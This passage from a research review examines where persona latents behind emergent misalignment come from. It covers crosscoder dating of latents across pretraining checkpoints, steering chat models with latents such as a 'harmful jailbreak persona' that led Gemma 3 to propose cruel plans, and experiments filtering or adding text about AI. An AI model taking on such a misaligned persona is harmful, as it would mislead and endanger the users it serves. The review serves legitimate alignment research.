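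A persona latent depends on context, so by this pattern it should form fairly late. The evil vector in Olmo 3 worked after about as many tokens as in 5,000 steps of Pythia's training, a point before most of Pythia's context-sensitive latents form. The two models are too different for a close comparison, but a broad direction for evil may well form before the more specific latents in a dictionary.

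Ge and colleagues also found that a latent's direction before step 1,000 was almost at right angles to its direction afterwards, and that it rotated slowly from then on. Searching very early snapshots for a direction taken from the finished model could therefore miss a concept that the model already represented along a different direction.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, dated latents by their effect on a task. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about one billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they estimated how much setting a latent to zero would weaken the model's preference for a correct verb form over an incorrect one. If E₁ and E₂ are the sizes of this effect at an earlier and a later checkpoint, the Relative Indirect Effect is

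E₂ / (E₁ + E₂)

Effects of 0.1 and 0.3 give a score of 0.75, meaning the latent matters more at the later checkpoint. In Pythia, the important latents at 1 billion tokens detected particular word fragments, while later ones detected grammatical classes such as plural nouns for people. In BLOOM, which is multilingual, separate latents for individual languages were later replaced by latents shared across languages.

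Neither study was designed to find persona latents, and the latents they analyse in detail concern grammar, repeated text and similar patterns. But Bayazit and colleagues' method would be easy to adapt to persona latents. Nadaf measures misalignment by comparing the probabilities of a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same question, and this comparison could replace the one between verb forms. Researchers would need a model family with both early checkpoints and a chat version, such as Olmo 3. With the chat model as the last snapshot, they could follow a persona latent from its first appearance to its use by the assistant.

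### How sparsity distorts the dates

Bayazit and colleagues trained their crosscoders with the same kind of L1 penalty that causes Complete Shrinkage. The penalty that Ge and colleagues used levels off for strong activations but acts on weak ones much as L1 does. Either penalty could make a concept seem to emerge later in pretraining than it did.

Suppose a concept's strength at five snapshots is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With an L1 penalty of weight 1, the crosscoder learns each strength minus 0.5, or zero if the result is negative. This gives 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Researchers who date the latent to the first snapshot at which it reaches 30 percent of its maximum would then choose the fourth snapshot instead of the second, which is correct. If the last snapshot is a chat model in which post-training has sharply amplified the persona, the latent could even appear to begin in that model.

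Ge and colleagues checked their decoder lengths by training a linear classifier on each snapshot's activations to predict whether a latent fires. The classifier's error had an average correlation of −0.867 with the decoder length, which is good evidence that the lengths follow a concept's general rise and fall. But a correlation is not very sensitive to delay. In the example above, the true and learned strengths have a correlation of 0.95 although the dates differ by two snapshots. Dating a persona latent from the classifier's error would be safer, and would also work if the model had represented the concept with another direction earlier.

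Something similar to Latent Decoupling can happen over the course of training, when different latents represent the same concept at different times. Ge and colleagues found three latents for long stretches of repeated text, each of which existed during a separate period. A researcher who looked only at the last one would date the concept much too late. Larger dictionaries split the concept into more latents. The problem mostly affected latents that fire often, so a latent for a rare persona may be less prone to it, but researchers should still search the decoders at earlier snapshots for similar directions.

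A snapshot crosscoder can also date a persona too early. All snapshots contribute to a latent's activation, so the later models, which represent the persona well, largely determine where it fires. Suppose it fires on villains' speeches, most of which contain insults. An early model that represents only insults will have a consistent direction on the same tokens, so the latent will get a sizeable decoder vector for that model. The persona will then appear to date from when the model learned to represent insults. Researchers could check for this by testing the early snapshots on villains' speeches that contain no insults.

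The Relative Indirect Effect doesn't avoid these problems. If crosscoder training has wrongly set a latent's decoder to zero at one checkpoint, removing the latent there changes nothing, so its measured effect is also zero. One Pythia latent, for the word fragment "man", had relative effects of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. The model may have stopped using the concept and started again, or another latent may have represented it at 4 billion tokens.

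### Searching one million web documents

Even accurately dating a latent does not identify the text it came from. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* looks for that text by searching for documents that activate persona latents in four chat models. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, which made 17 to 35 percent of its answers misaligned. They fine-tuned other copies on good advice about the same subjects.

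They used public SAEs to rank latents by how much more active they were in the harmful version than in the good one, which cancels out changes that come only from the subject matter. They chose 126 candidates based on descriptions of the highest-ranked latents and steered the aligned models with each. The table's last column gives the highest rate of misaligned answers at which no more than 10 percent of answers were incoherent.

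| Chat model | Latents tested | Latents that caused misalignment | Strongest latent | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.08% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 24.58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.25% |

The strongest latent resembles the toxic persona that Wang and colleagues found. It activates on attempts to put the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode, and steering with it made Gemma 3 propose cruel plans as an assistant that called itself harmful. In the other three models, the chosen candidates averaged between 2.2 and 4.6 percent misaligned answers, while random latents from the same highly ranked group averaged at most 0.2 percent at their best steering strength, so the effect doesn't come from steering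 in general.

The researchers then took one million web documents from the Olmo 3 pretraining mixture, in equal numbers from 24 topics. They ranked the documents by average activation for each of 23 latents that cause misalignment. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and cynical or mocking commentary. Many came from blogs, opinion pages and fan sites. Latents related to jailbreaks also activated on documents about getting around restrictions. Because every topic contributed equally, the ranking shows which kinds of text activate a latent but not how common those kinds are in pretraining.

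Fine-tuning a model on the 1,000 documents that the search ranked highest for a latent raised that latent's activation in 21 of 23 cases. In eight cases, the increase was among the 200 largest.

### Human-written and synthetic versions

The researchers also tested whether the documents could cause emergent misalignment. For three latents, they selected 1,000 top documents and had a model write a user prompt to go with each. In one version of the data, GPT-4o-mini cleaned up the document and kept its content and tone. In the other, it used the document only as inspiration for a new prompt and answer.

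The human-written version never produced more than 4.58 percent misaligned answers, and 32 percent of the answers in that run were incoherent. With the synthetic version, Gemma 3 gave 10.42 percent misaligned answers and just under 10 percent incoherent ones. The same model gave 3.96 percent misaligned answers when the synthetic data was based on randomly chosen documents. Across models and learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times as high with the selected documents as with random ones.

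The content of the documents therefore matters, although the effect is small. Each test had only 240 answers, so 10.42 percent is 25 of them. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pretraining to the assistant role, and that synthetic answers do this efficiently. This fits the results, but the human-written answers may have failed because they don't read like an assistant's replies. The researchers leave open whether the question-and-answer structure or some property of model-written text explains the difference.

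The failure of human-written text also doesn't count against a pretraining origin. Text that helps form a persona over billions of tokens of pretraining may not be able to make a finished chat model adopt that persona with 1,000 documents.

### Latents in models that have already been post-trained

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* argues that if persona latents are present before fine-tuning, they "must originate from pre-training." This doesn't follow, because all four models had already been post-trained. Arditi and Chen also trained the Llama and Qwen SAEs on chat models, so those SAEs could include latents that post-training created.

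The strongest latent's origin in pretraining is especially doubtful because the latent responds to jailbreaks, which developers often include in safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) lists WildJailbreak, a dataset of jailbreak prompts, among the sources of Olmo 3's post-training data. If Gemma's developers used similar data, post-training could have created a latent for a jailbroken assistant.

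The web documents don't settle whether a latent comes from pretraining. A latent that formed in response to jailbreak prompts might well activate on a blog post about getting round restrictions, because the two are similar. A better test would be to run the base versions of the four models on the same documents. If the same villains produced the highest values along a latent's direction, the latent would probably predate post-training.

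The researchers are more cautious when they discuss limitations. The developers of the four models haven't published their pretraining data, so the Olmo 3 corpus is only a stand-in. The ranking is also a correlation, so it doesn't show that any document helped the model learn a latent. The researchers say the direct test would be to filter or add such documents during pretraining, but that this was beyond their computing budget. Repeating the search with Olmo 3 itself would at least remove the need for a stand-in.

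### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice and colleagues changed the pretraining data, but they studied behaviour, not latents. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens and then mid-trained on 50 billion. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For another, they removed documents about AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings, and resampled the remaining text to replace them. The filter flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data. The other two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which were about misaligned AI systems for one model and aligned AI systems for the other. The synthetic documents made up about 1 percent of the total.

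The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios based on articles but not those based on textbooks. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option when addressed as an AI assistant.

| Training data | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
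| Misaligned AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training. When told in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option in 34 percent of the article scenarios, and the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose it in 9 percent.

This is good evidence that text about AI influences how a model behaves as an AI, though each condition had only one pretraining run. The effects also didn't always survive post-training. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI was more misaligned than the unfiltered model before post-training, but less misaligned afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training.

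They also tried adding the synthetic documents only in mid-training, or in a short stage after it. This changed the base models' choices more than adding them throughout. Since broad directions for evil can form very early, late documents may mostly change which character the model associates with AI, but the behavioural results can't confirm this.

Tice and colleagues did not examine the models' latents, but they released the models partly so that others could, and they name model diffing as future work. The model without AI text might lack a latent for misaligned AI systems, or it might have the latent but use it less when addressed as an AI. The second is quite plausible, because the filter left human villains in the corpus. It also fits the finding that adding documents about aligned AI did not prevent emergent misalignment, since a harmful persona could still have been available for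 a narrow fine-tune to strengthen.

Tice and colleagues also cite work by Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2025), which they summarize as showing that toxic text in pretraining helps models learn representations of harmful output and can make the finished models safer. This is closer to a causal claim about latents, although it concerns toxicity in general rather than a kind of character.

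### Twin models

To find out whether certain text causes a persona latent, researchers would need to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes that text. For the toxic persona, that text would be speech by morally questionable characters in fiction and non-fiction. One model would be trained on the full corpus. For the other, researchers would replace these passages with similar ones in which the speakers behave decently, keeping the amount of fiction and dialogue the same. A third model should have an equal amount of unrelated text replaced, to show how much replacing text affects the latents regardless of its content.

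Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds, because even models trained on the same data differ. Tice and colleagues report about 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours per run, so three versions with three seeds each would take around 180,000 GPU-hours. Much smaller models may be enough, since *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* cites work that reproduced emergent misalignment in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

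The mid-training data should contain no chat transcripts. All the models should then get the same post-training, with as few villains and jailbreaks as possible, because post-training could otherwise supply the persona that the researchers removed. The researchers should look for the latent before and after post-training.

Separately trained models can represent the same concept along unrelated directions, so a cosine similarity between their latents would mean little. A crosscoder can still compare the models because it learns separate decoders for each one. Researchers should train several crosscoders with different seeds and use Latent Scaling to check any latent that seems to be missing from one model. They should also train a crosscoder on two models trained on the same full corpus, as a null comparison.

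Researchers could check the result with a method that doesn't use a learned dictionary. Asking each model to write about a malicious character would put the twin trained on little text about such people at a disadvantage. Researchers could instead give both models the same new passages, as Nadaf did with answers read under two descriptions of the speaker, and compute a persona direction for each model from the difference in activations. Steering each model with its own direction would show whether the two directions have similar effects.

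The results could turn out in several ways:

| Twin without the text, before post-training | Same twin after post-training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Latent missing | Latent missing | The latent depends on the removed text |
| Latent missing | Latent present | Post-training can create the latent |
| Latent weaker than in the controls | Latent as strong as in the controls | The text contributes, but post-training makes up for its absence |
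| Latent unchanged | Latent unchanged | Other pretraining text is enough |

The last result is a real possibility for the toxic persona, because cruelty appears in news, history and arguments online, and no filter would catch all of it. Removing 25, 50 and then 100 percent of the passages the filter finds would help. If the latent weakens at each step, it probably depends on those passages, even if it never disappears.

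Adding text is easier to control. Researchers could invent a kind of character with an unusual combination of traits and include stories about it in only one twin's pretraining data. Any latent for that combination would have a known origin, as the planted facts did in the *Delta-Crosscoder* experiments. After post-training, researchers could test whether a crosscoder correctly identifies the latent as shared with the base model. They could also test whether fine-tuning only on answers in that character's style makes the assistant adopt the character's other traits.

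The models that Tice and colleagues released already allow a smaller version of the experiment. Some of them were trained on the synthetic AI documents only in mid-training and share a pretraining checkpoint with the unfiltered model. Their directions should therefore be fairly easy to compare, and researchers could use a crosscoder to look for a latent that represents an aligned or misaligned AI character in one model but not the other. With a single run per version, any difference could be due to chance, but mid-training is only about a tenth as long as pretraining, so repeating it with new seeds would take far less compute than training new matched models from the start.
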